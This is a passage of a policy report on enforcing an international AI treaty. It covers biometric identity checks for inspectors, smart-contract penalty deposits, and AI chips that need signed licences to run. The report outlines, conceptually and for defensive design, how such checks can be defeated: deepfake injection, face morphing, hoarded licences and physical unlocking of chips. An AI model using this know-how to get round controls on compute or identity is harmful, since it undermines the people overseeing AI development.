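By late 2025 more than 15 million people had enrolled in the system. At one false match per million comparisons, each newcomer would falsely match about 15 of them, and almost nobody could join. Even at two per billion, the system would wrongly reject about 3% of newcomers, so it needs an even lower error rate.

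Regulators objected mainly to how the company obtained consent and handled the data. Spain ordered it to stop collecting biometrics in March 2024, and South Korea fined it about 1.1 billion won that September. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads the case for the European Union, ordered it to offer a proper way to delete data. Brazil barred it from paying people for iris scans in January 2025, and in May a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometrics it had collected there.

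Deletion conflicts with the system's purpose, because once the company has erased every trace of someone's iris template, it can no longer tell if that person enrols again. A treaty agency would have the same problem with operators who had lost their licences. It would have to keep their templates for as long as the ban lasted, and the treaty would need to include this rule.

World ID would do little to help find a banned researcher, since it is designed to hide who people are. It might stop one person from opening fifty accounts to rent chips in small, unreported batches. But a company could pay fifty people to open one account each, and each would pass as a unique human.

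### Forged captures

Grother distinguishes two ways of deceiving a face check. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a photograph, screen or mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. The attacker may want to look like someone else or, if they are on a watch list, unlike their own enrolled picture.

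Liveness checks look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. The software may measure the depth of the face, measure how the skin reflects changing light or ask the person to turn their head. These checks work best against presentation attacks. A good deepfake can show a head turn on request, so defending against injection requires proof that the images came from a genuine camera. The camera could sign each image with a private key, but an attacker who extracted the key could sign forgeries. A staffed gate has an advantage over a phone app because a guard can watch the inspector step up to a sealed camera, which avoids much of this difficulty.

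An impostor can also attack the enrolment process. Face-morphing software blends pictures of two people into one that resembles both. Grother describes how an accomplice could submit such a picture with a passport application, so that either person could use the passport. Software that examines only the picture can detect morphs made by methods it was trained on, but does badly with new ones. Comparing the passport picture with a live photo of the holder works better. A treaty agency could avoid the problem by photographing its inspectors itself and refusing pictures supplied by them or their governments.

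People can replace a stolen password or identity card, but not their face, irises or fingerprints. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its records of government employees and applicants. A treaty agency's biometric records of its inspectors would be an obvious target for the same kind of theft.

Engineers can limit the damage by scrambling each template with a secret value before storing it. If someone steals the database, the agency can scramble new captures in a different way, and the stolen templates will no longer match. This does not help against a thief who has a picture of the original face. Grother rates faces as easy to steal, because anyone can photograph a person in public. Stealing a fingerprint requires a mark left on a surface or a sharp close-up photograph. Irises are difficult to photograph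 at a distance, and brown eyes require near-infrared light. An agency should therefore assume that its opponents already have photographs of its inspectors' faces, and rely on supervised captures and a second proof of identity, such as a card.

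## Smart contracts that hold deposits and pay penalties

Once an inspector has proved her identity and signed a report of a violation, a smart contract could take the deposit that the violator made when it joined the treaty, without other governments having to agree on a response.

### The case for automatic penalties

*Fully-automated liberalism* (Reinsberg, 2020) makes a detailed case for smart contracts between states, using climate policy as the example. Each state would deposit money in the contract. If a state missed its emissions target, the contract would take that state's deposit and distribute the value as digital tokens to people who had planted trees.

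Reinsberg expects these contracts to help establish facts, because they could draw on prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event has happened. They could also make it cheaper for one group to compensate another. When President Trump decided to leave the Paris Agreement, citing expected job losses in carbon-intensive industries, companies including Apple and Google objected. Reinsberg suggests that smart contracts could have let companies that gain from a low-carbon economy pay the affected workers.

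A deposit helps enforcement mainly by giving other states a reason to believe a government's promise. It also binds that government's successors, who would lose the money by breaking the promise. The contract can be written to take effect only once enough states comply, so no state has to risk going first.

Reinsberg also notes that this might fail because powerful states have the most to lose from penalties they cannot escape, so they may stay out or promise only trivial things. This problem would be worst for an AI treaty, which would achieve little without the United States and China.

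*The Potential of Smart Treaties* (2020), a draft essay, applies the idea to arms control. If several sources reported that a country was building forbidden missile sites, a contract could take part of its deposit. In a piece with the same title, Rangeley and Mignano (2024) discuss uses such as non-aggression treaties.

### Who decides that a violation has happened

*Smart treaties* (Lehmann 2025), a reply to Reinsberg, also uses a non-aggression treaty as its test case. The fictional Nation A and Nation B each fear that the other will strike first. Both deposit money, and the contract is supposed to give an attacker's deposit to the victim. Then Nation A reports an attack and Nation B denies it. The contract can use only data on the ledger, and neither nation trusts the other to report honestly. A third party has to decide whether an attack occurred, so the penalty depends on that party's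 judgement.

Reinsberg would let a prediction market decide whether Nation B had attacked. Traders would buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if it had, and a price of 95 cents would mean they thought an attack very likely. Lehmann objects that somebody still has to establish what happened before the tickets can pay out. The market could instead use the price as the answer, but then anyone could change the answer by trading. If Nation A would receive a $4 billion deposit once the price passed 95 cents, it could spend nearly $4 billion pushing the price up and still profit.

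This objection doesn't fully apply to Augur, one of the markets that Reinsberg cites. Augur's token holders report the outcome, and they have a reason to be honest because false reports would make their tokens less valuable. That may be enough for small bets. But if a controlling share of the tokens cost less than $4 billion, a state could buy them, report a false attack and still make a profit. Reinsberg accepts that an expert organisation may be a better judge of highly technical questions, which would include most disputes about AI training.

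Lehmann also doubts that states would let internet-connected sensors decide whether a penalty is due. A faulty reading could trigger a payment, and whoever ran the sensors would become the third party that the sensors were meant to replace.

### An arbitrator with one key of three

The usual way to include a human arbitrator is a threshold signature. Nation A, Nation B and the arbitrator each hold a private key, and the contract moves money only when two of the three sign, so none of them can take it alone. The nations can settle without the arbitrator if they agree, and if they don't, the arbitrator decides by signing with one of them.

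An arbitrator bribed by Nation A could still help it take Nation B's entire deposit, and a larger deposit makes a larger bribe worthwhile. The parties could replace the single arbitrator with a panel of five, three of whom must sign. If a forfeited deposit goes to the accuser, each nation can profit from a false accusation. Sending it to a neutral fund removes that motive but leaves the victim of a real attack without compensation.

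Lehmann concludes that automatic enforcement, the main advantage that supporters claim, is unlikely to exist. That is true of the ruling, which a person still has to make, but the payment that follows can be automatic. No government then has to vote for sanctions or bear their cost, and the loser cannot refuse to pay. This would remove one of Iklé's difficulties, although an ordinary escrow account, in which a third party holds the money, can do the same.

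### Two accounts that held billions

A smart contract can pay out only what the parties have already put in. Lehmann compares it to a ticket machine, which can return only the money inside it. The closest precedents Lehmann finds are two escrow accounts, one holding $3.95 billion from Iran in 1981 and the other holding $4.6 billion from Libya in 2003 (the amounts are in 2024 dollars).

President Carter had frozen Iranian assets after the seizure of American hostages, so Iran already had no access to the money when the United States moved about $8 billion of it into escrow under the Algiers Accords of January 1981. Algeria's central bank then confirmed that the 52 hostages had left Iran safely. On the Algerian bank's instructions, the Bank of England paid $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to settle Iranian loans, according to a ruling by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal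 (1986). In smart-contract terms, Algeria's central bank was in effect the oracle and the Bank of England the custodian.

That August, another $1 billion of Iran's assets went into a Security Account at a Dutch bank, to pay any claims the tribunal upheld against Iran. Lehmann's figure probably refers to this account. Iran had to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and for years it did. On 5 November 1992 the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore it. Iran argued that the account held enough because the remaining private claims came to no more than $62 million before interest.

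The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) found Iran in breach of its promise to add money to the account, but did not order it to pay because the judges expected it to comply. Nearly four years later, the tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) recorded that Iran had still added nothing. Iran replied that it had paid every award against it. The money already in the account was useful, but the promise to add more was as hard to enforce as any other treaty promise. A smart contract could have reported the shortfall within seconds, but it could not have collected the missing $246 million from Iran.

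Libya's deposit was compensation for the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Libya began moving $2.7 billion to the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland in August 2003, according to Dawn's *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*. The terms for each victim were $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Fox News, 2015). A program could easily have handled these conditions because each was a public act by a government or the UN. MyJoyOnline later reported that the families had received $8 million each and that Libya still owed them $2 million, although the original deposit was large enough to cover the full amount.

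Neither case is a close precedent for a deposit under an arms treaty, because neither government voluntarily put up money that it would lose if it later built a forbidden weapon. Libya was paying for a past attack, and most of Iran's money went to existing debts and claims.

### Cryptocurrency or ordinary money

Lehmann assumes that a smart treaty would have to use cryptocurrency on a public ledger, where anyone could read its terms and balances. If the currency lost half its value, the penalty would too. Governments might also struggle to get enough of the currency. In 2024 the Bitcoin network created about $30 million of new currency a day, so a state that supplied a tenth of its computing power would need about three and a half years to earn $4 billion. Buying the currency is faster, but a very large purchase could raise the price, and a very large sale could lower it.

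A permissioned ledger holding ordinary money would avoid most of these problems. The parties could use digital tokens that each stood for one dollar in a bank, and only they would see the balances. *The Potential of Smart Treaties* suggests using digital currencies issued by central banks, but says that connecting them would require unprecedented agreement among the main financial powers.

But a bank would have to hold the dollars, and if its government froze the account, the contract would be moving tokens that nobody could exchange. Iran's experience shows that governments do freeze such accounts. Lehmann sees putting money outside every nation's jurisdiction as the main advantage of smart treaties, and a deposit held in ordinary money loses that advantage. The parties could divide the deposit equally among central banks in four countries, so that no single government could freeze more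 than a quarter. They would still have to trust those banks, and if they do, a written escrow agreement could do nearly everything the smart contract does.

### How large the deposit must be

Let G be the gain from cheating, D the deposit, and q the chance that others discover the cheating and the arbitrator accepts the evidence. (Here q combines two chances, detection and response, that the earlier arithmetic kept apart.) A cheat gains G and loses D with probability q, so its expected profit is G − qD. Cheating does not pay on average if

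D ≥ G/q

If the gain is $10 billion and q is one half, the deposit has to be at least $20 billion. An extra loss of $10 billion would be enough if the response also cancelled the gain, as in the earlier arithmetic. But a state that has secretly trained a forbidden model still has the model after losing its deposit.

A deposit of exactly G/q leaves a cheat no worse off on average, so the parties would want a margin. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) defines a stronger form of security, in which honesty must be more profitable than every alternative by more than a chosen amount. With a margin of $1 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $22 billion.

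Honest states could also lose their deposits by mistake. A 2% chance each year of wrongly losing $20 billion would cost a state an average of $400 million a year. Such mistakes also weaken the deterrent. If an honest state has a 2% chance of losing its deposit and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating adds only 48 percentage points to the risk, and the deposit has to rise to about $20.8 billion to deter cheating as well as before.

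The gain from leading in AI could be far more than $10 billion. The table also uses an assumed value for G of $1.75 trillion, which is comparable to the stock-market value of a very large technology company.

| Chance that cheating is found and accepted (q) | Deposit for a $10 billion gain | Yearly cost of a 2% risk of wrongful seizure | Deposit for a $1.75 trillion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $222 million | $1.9 trillion |
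| 50% | $20 billion | $400 million | $3.5 trillion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $8.75 trillion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $17.5 trillion |

If q is one half, the AI deposit would be about 760 times what Libya paid in. A company's value is only a rough guide to the gain, because much of it may come from products that a treaty would allow, and it excludes what a government would pay for a military advantage. But even if the true gain were a tenth as large, each state would have to deposit $350 billion.

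A deposit also works only once, because after the contract has taken it, the state has nothing more to lose by continuing to cheat unless it pays in again. Iran's refusal to replenish the Security Account suggests that a state in breach may not make a second payment.

### Contracts that make threats believable

Reinsberg values smart contracts because they stop a government from going back on a promise. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, the computer scientists Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) explain that smart contracts can also stop it from going back on a threat. The paper represents a game as a tree of possible moves and a smart contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves.

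In their example, a leader wants a follower to give in, which would gain the leader 1 and cost the follower 1. If the follower refuses, the leader can choose an outcome that is infinitely bad for both. A rational leader would never choose it, so the threat is empty. But if the leader first deploys a contract that removes the leader's other responses to a refusal, the threat becomes credible and the follower gives in.

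This could happen with treaty deposits. Suppose Nation A and Nation B had no arbitrator, and both had to sign before the contract would return their deposits of $20 billion each. As the treaty neared its end, Nation A could give control of its signature to a second program, which would sign only if Nation B gave up a disputed island. If Nation B refused, both deposits would stay locked permanently. Nation B could normally expect Nation A to back down to save its own $20 billion, but the program would leave Nation A unable to do so. A 2-of-3 arrangement prevents this, because Nation B could recover its deposit with its own signature and the arbitrator's.

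In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy a contract that does nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry. Contracts can also respond to each other, which makes the results harder to predict. With two contracts, and every move visible to every player, a computer can find the result in time proportional to the number of positions times the number of possible endings. With no limit on the number of contracts, computer scientists believe the problem has no efficient general solution. Treaty drafters could keep the problem manageable by requiring that people, not other programs, control the signing keys.

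The same inability to back down makes a penalty deposit useful. Such a commitment does not require software, as the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran shows.

### Treaty terms that resist coding

Some treaty terms are easy to program. Reinsberg gives the example of the Paris Agreement's condition for taking effect, which was ratification by 55 states that produced 55% of global emissions. Other terms require judgement. The draft superintelligence treaty would let a state act on "credible evidence" of a dangerous project, and a program cannot determine whether evidence is credible.

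States often want this vagueness. Reinsberg notes that they add escape clauses and reservations to treaties so that a rule won't bind them if circumstances change. A fully automatic contract would have to specify every possible situation in advance.

Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, finds similar habits in private contracts. People leave terms vague to keep a long relationship flexible, and they often choose not to enforce clear ones. Suppose a flood makes State A three days late in submitting its register of AI chips. The other states might accept an apology and ask for better backups. An automatic penalty would remove that choice and could damage State A's goodwill toward them.

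Parties can dispute even an exact number. The Algiers Accords set the Security Account's minimum at $500 million, but Iran argued that a smaller balance was enough because the clause existed only to ensure that claims were paid. The tribunal rejected this reading in 2000, eight years after Iran stopped topping up the account. A smart contract would have applied the minimum without any argument, but this is an advantage only if the minimum still suits the circumstances.

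*Contracts Ex Machina* (Werbach and Cornell, 2017) points out that contract law exists mainly to settle grievances after something has gone wrong, whereas a smart contract is meant to guarantee performance beforehand. When the code produces a result that the parties did not intend, they will still want a judge. *The Governance of Blockchain Dispute Resolution* (Allen, Lane and Poblet, 2020) lists likely causes of such disputes, including unforeseen events, a faulty oracle and disagreement about what the code means, and describes start-ups that offer private arbitration for them.

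A treaty could combine the two approaches. After a serious accusation, the contract would immediately freeze the deposit so that the accused state could not withdraw it, but would pay the penalty only after a hearing. A wrongly accused state would get its deposit back after losing access to it for some months.

Fully automatic penalties make more sense for small, clear breaches. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) uses a simple model of international trade to show that payments tied to easily verified facts can solve some problems that incomplete contracts leave. A missed deadline is one such fact. In an invented example, if a state gained $50 million by delaying its chip register, and other states noticed and proved the delay 80% of the time, a deposit of $62.5 million would be enough to offset the expected gain. The drafters could add a short grace period for delays caused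 by floods.

### Errors in the code

In June 2016 an attacker took cryptocurrency then worth $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the public ledger Ethereum. The fund's code ran as written, but its programmers had made a mistake. The code sent out money before it reduced the recipient's recorded balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

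Ethereum's users and developers then altered the ledger to undo the theft. Lehmann notes that this raised concerns, because people had relied on contracts to run exactly as written. Reinsberg calls the change an ad hoc human decision, since nobody had agreed beforehand how to deal with an attack.

Programmers can prevent many such errors through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every case within the specification, including those that ordinary tests miss because nobody thought to try them, and a computer can check each step. For a treaty deposit, the specification might require that the contract never pay without two valid signatures and never pay out the same deposit twice. A proof of the second property would have ruled out the DAO's error.

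Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some machine-checkable proofs about software, which reduces that work. A contract that holds deposits can be much shorter than an operating system, so the work required is no longer a good reason to use such a contract without a proof.

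A proof shows only that the contract meets its specification. If the drafters forgot to specify what happens to the deposits when the treaty ends, a contract that has been proved correct could still keep them locked forever. The proof also assumes that the oracle's reports are true and that nobody has stolen a key.

The parties therefore still need a way to correct mistakes, which they could abuse. On the ten-state ledger described earlier, seven governments could agree to run altered software that reversed a payment, either to repair an error or to spare an ally a penalty it deserved. A rule in the old code could not stop them, because they would no longer be running that code. If the deposits were dollars in a bank, the bank would have to choose which version of the ledger to follow.

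## AI chips that need signed permission to run

A state that forfeits its treaty deposit still has its chips and any forbidden model it has trained. Some researchers would instead build AI chips that stop working unless someone has recently signed permission for them to keep running.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested one such scheme in *d/acc* in January 2025. He would start with liability law, under which the users, suppliers or developers of an AI system pay for the harm it causes. If stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time.

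Manufacturers would build a trusted component into every industrial AI machine, but not into consumer devices. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would sign a permission. The machine's owner would pass it to the component, which would check all three signatures against public keys stored inside it and, if they were valid, let the machine run for another week. If even one body refused to sign, every machine would stop when its current permission ran out.

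The machines would stop when their permission expired, so nobody would have to find them or order them to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that permission has to expire because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. An owner who blocked all outside messages would also block the next permission, and the chip would stop.

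The three bodies would sign a single permission for all machines. It would contain no serial number, so a copy that works in Texas would also work in Shenzhen. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin does not explain how the component would know which week it is. If it only counted its own running time, an owner could leave a machine switched off for a year, collect 52 unused permissions and use them to run the machine during a year-long pause. The usual remedy is for each chip to produce a new random number that the signers must include in their reply. That would make every permission specific to one chip, which Buterin wants to avoid. The component would therefore need a tamper-resistant clock that keeps running while the machine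 is off.

### What the blockchain adds

During a pause, the three bodies could secretly sign a permission and give it to one favoured army, whose machines would run while everyone else's stayed idle. To prevent this, Buterin suggests an optional check that would make the component require a zero-knowledge proof that the permission has appeared on a blockchain. Anyone could then copy the permission, so the bodies could not restart their own machines without letting everyone else restart theirs.

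The blockchain only makes the permission public. The component enforces it, so the blockchain can't stop a machine whose component is missing or faulty. The blockchain also can't help the three bodies decide whether a pause is justified.

Even the protection against secret permissions depends on who runs the ledger. On the ten-state ledger described earlier, seven states can approve an entry. If the army's allies controlled seven of the computers, they could approve a private version of the ledger that contained the permission and hide it from the other three states. The component receives only the data its owner passes to it, so it would accept the proof.

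A large public ledger would make this harder, because more participants would have to collude. But the component would have to identify the genuine ledger for as long as the machine lasted. When Ethereum's users reversed the DAO theft in 2016, some kept running the unaltered ledger, and a component built before the split would have needed a rule for choosing between the two ledgers.

### Licences for one chip at a time

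Offline licensing gives each chip its own permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version intended for American export controls. A regulator signs a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

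When the chip starts, it checks the regulator's signature on the licence file and confirms that the file carries the chip's identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot reuse a licence. It then records the number, counts down the cycles and stops at zero unless it has another licence. The owner can request and receive licences by email, so the chip never has to go online.

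Existing chips may have too little memory to record used licences for long. The record has to go into memory that the owner cannot reset, and Petrie guesses that chips may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, weekly licences would fill the memory in less than two years. Monthly licences would take more than eight years to fill it, but a regulator who wanted to stop the chips might have to wait a month. Owners could also save up licences before a pause, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after getting proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its earlier ones.

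*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using similar licences, measured in arithmetic operations, as an international pause button. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a variant from RAND in which an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance. If every chip in the world slowed this much, computing power would fall by 99%, the top of Buterin's range.

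Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware, the software built into a device, to the circuits themselves. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", each controlling an essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Each block would produce its own random number for the authority to sign, so old licences could not be reused. Petrie's illustrative figures, a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two renewals a day, imply two billion licences a day, compared with three signatures a week from the three bodies in Buterin's proposal. Servers could handle that volume, but the authority would have to keep its private keys in constant use instead of locking them in a vault.

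### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A simple off-switch cannot distinguish medical research from a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, placed between the AI chip and the outside world. If anyone tried to break in, the system would erase its private keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

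The guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation used to produce it. The system could add up these receipts to track how much computation a developer had used to train a model, and block any step that would exceed a limit. Other rules could restrict where the chip runs, require safety tests during training, or prevent a powerful model from leaving approved machines.

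The rules would arrive as firmware updates. The chip's owner, one government or a group of states could sign them, depending on the arrangement. The processor might stop the chip if, for example, the owner failed to install an update every three months. Large training runs could also require a separate licence that expires.

If a licence ran out, the chip could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, such as running approved models or working in a cluster too small to be dangerous. A hospital's software could then keep running during a pause in AI development, whereas Buterin's scheme might shut it down. The risk is that the signers could not reliably withdraw these basic permissions later, even if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

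Two states could also use the system without a common authority. Each would irreversibly bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, and the chips would prove this to the other state. The states could take turns binding a few chips at a time, so neither would bear the whole risk of going first. Of these arrangements, this one most resembles a smart contract, with each state putting up its ability to train AI instead of a deposit.

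The guarantee processor can check only the computation. It cannot detect whether someone using a model to find weaknesses in software intends to repair or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes a similar distinction for offline licences. A chip can enforce a budget and an expiry date, but people have to decide whether an AI system has caused harm, so the real authority lies with whoever holds the signing key.

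### What exists so far

None of these systems is in use. In April 2026, Ansari rated off-switches, hardware-enforced licences and flexHEG as technically plausible, and joint control of training runs by several signing parties as speculative. Ansari found no working prototype of any of the four.

| Design | Who signs | What expires | What the chip checks | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's weekly permission | Three international bodies, all of which must agree | Permission for every machine, after a week | Three signatures and, optionally, publication on a blockchain | Outline in an essay |
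| Offline licence | One regulator, or several together | One chip's allowance of clock cycles | Signature, chip number and licence number | Paper designs |
| FlexHEG | The owner, a government or a group of states | Firmware, and licences for some uses | Training size, location, safety tests or other agreed rules | Early designs |

Some parts of such a system already exist. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and can refuse older versions. Intel has sold a product, On Demand, that unlocks chip features under licence. Petrie estimated in 2024, without access to the chips' unpublished details, that engineers could build a rough firmware version of offline licensing in three months. If that is roughly right, chipmakers' lack of interest is probably a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

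### Chips already sold

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers designs built into new chips, equipment added to existing ones, and changes to firmware. A firmware update is the quickest way to reach chips that customers already own, but the customers have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. A company that buys new chips every year would probably comply, but a smuggler or a government that planned to break the treaty would keep the old firmware.

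Engineers might also add a guarantee processor to existing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

Putting the controls inside new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chips, then four more years for them to become sufficiently widespread. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035.

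To cut the world's compute by 90%, the signers must control chips that provide at least 90% of it. Suppose total computing power doubled every year, every new chip had the component and nobody retired an old one. A 90% cut would become possible after 3.3 years, when the old chips provided a tenth of the total, and a 99% cut after 6.6 years, when they provided a hundredth.

### Chips made outside the scheme

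A country that makes its own unlicensed chips similarly limits how much computing power the signers can switch off. If it has 15% of the world's total, they can switch off at most 85%. Even a country with 5% would cause a problem, because during a full pause it would own almost all the industrial AI compute still running. Any signer that feared that country would hesitate to start a pause.

For now, only a few countries make advanced chips, and their governments could insist that every new chip include the component. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, and that only three companies, one each from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, made the most advanced types, with the Taiwanese company in the lead. These countries' advantage may not last, although experts disagree about how far behind China is. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export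 controls lead a rival to develop its own chip industry faster. Selling China chips that a foreign body could switch off would probably have the same effect.

Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlicensed ones, but they argue that the agreement could still hold if the other parties noticed quickly. In their simple model, states stay in if a defector's chance of winning the AI race is no more than 75%, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

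A government at exactly those limits would have little reason to prefer either choice. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If the government thought the risk of catastrophe was only 5%, defecting would be worth about 1.07, and leaving would be the better choice. The agreement's stability therefore depends partly on whether governments believe the warnings about AI.

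### Physical tampering

The owner of a chip can spend months in private trying to defeat its protections. Those on today's AI chips mainly keep customers of a shared data centre from spying on one another, and do not secure the chip against physical attack by its owner. Ansari expects better versions of these protections to stop most companies. Well-funded groups could attack selected chips, and a government laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any one chip, but would find it impractical to do this to thousands.

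Petrie's security blocks rely on this difference in scale. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits they control. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Ansari doubts that blocks as small as Petrie proposes could fit all the protections they need.

Unlocking far fewer than 10,000 chips could still matter. At the peak speed the draft superintelligence treaty assigns to an H100, 1,000 unlocked chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Petrie's security target would suit Buterin's plan, which tolerates some leakage, better than it would suit a treaty that a single hidden cluster could break.

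A government might do more damage by planting a weakness during design or manufacture, since the weakness could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that treaty chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Buterin also expects random inspections. A chip that enforces the rules by itself would therefore still need people to inspect it in person.

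### Military chips

Military exemptions would be difficult under Buterin's single permission but easy under licences for individual chips. A government that signs its own licences could stop renewing them for companies and keep renewing them for an army data centre. If several governments had to sign the licences, the others would at least have to consent to the exemption.

But a government would have to let outsiders switch off computers that its armed forces rely on. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to agree to that. It could instead sign the treaty but have its military chips made without the component. Inspectors would struggle to find these chips, because states guard military sites more closely than commercial data centres.

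Petrie and colleagues suggest a narrower use, in which FlexHEG could show that a state's civilian AI models run only in known civilian data centres and have not been moved into weapons. It might also verify the rules programmed into a military drone, but they consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip once a war begins.

### Suspicion of back doors

To its owner, a chip that needs someone else's permission to run has a back door. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and argued the following week that no chip should have a back door or a kill switch.

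American proposals mostly concern chips that might reach China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends supplementing export controls with periodic authorisation so that smugglers obtain fewer working chips. The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. However, Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

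Political interest in such controls grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a relationship that raised national-security concerns. *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) describes a renewed debate about whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips from China.

Buterin criticises export controls as "we trust our side, but not the other side". A treaty would require the United States to accept the same switch in its own data centres and share control of it. Neither the United States nor China appears to have taken a public position on a jointly controlled switch.

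Petrie and colleagues would address the suspicion by publishing the designs and letting rival experts question every choice. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to check that they match the design. If a manufacturer had altered one chip in every hundred, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the altered chips. Taking 300 H100s apart would destroy roughly $9 million worth of chips, at the draft treaty's implied price of about $31,000 each. If the manufacturer had altered only one chip in a thousand, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

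Sampling works only if the inspectors can recognise the alteration. It also cannot expose a flaw in the published design, since every chip would match that design. Even a chip with no alteration or flaw would stop running if the signers withheld permission. States that import their chips would have to accept this dependence on the signers, and Ansari expects many to find it unacceptable if one country holds the power to withhold permission.

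### How much time a compute cut would buy

If the signers withheld permission and the world's available compute fell by 90%, developers could gradually make up the loss by finding more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that each year a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to match an earlier result.

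If the signers divide compute by k and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, efficiency gains offset the cut after ln k / ln g years. The sixfold row below uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the other rows assume slower progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a tenfold cut (90%) | Time to offset a hundredfold cut (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
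| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

At the sixfold rate, a 90% cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, would not be enough for a two-year pause. By the end of the second year, developers could do the equivalent of 3.6 times their original work, compared with 36% of it after a 99% cut. The 90% cut would still delay progress, because without it developers would have both the better methods and all their compute.

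The sixfold row assumes that researchers keep finding improvements just as quickly with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Their progress would probably slow, since they test new methods by running experiments on the same chips. If AI systems did much of the research, the cut in compute would also mean fewer of those systems could run.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This supports the worry that developers could work around a compute cut. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests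 that a severe cut would slow the search for better algorithms too.

Kaplan's account is a reason to prefer Buterin's broad cut to a limit on individual training runs. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of those Claude models and let researchers run any number of smaller experiments. Switching off most industrial chips would restrict those experiments too. It is uncertain how much this would slow algorithmic progress, because Kaplan was describing years in which AI companies were adding compute, and nobody has observed the field after a 90% loss of compute.

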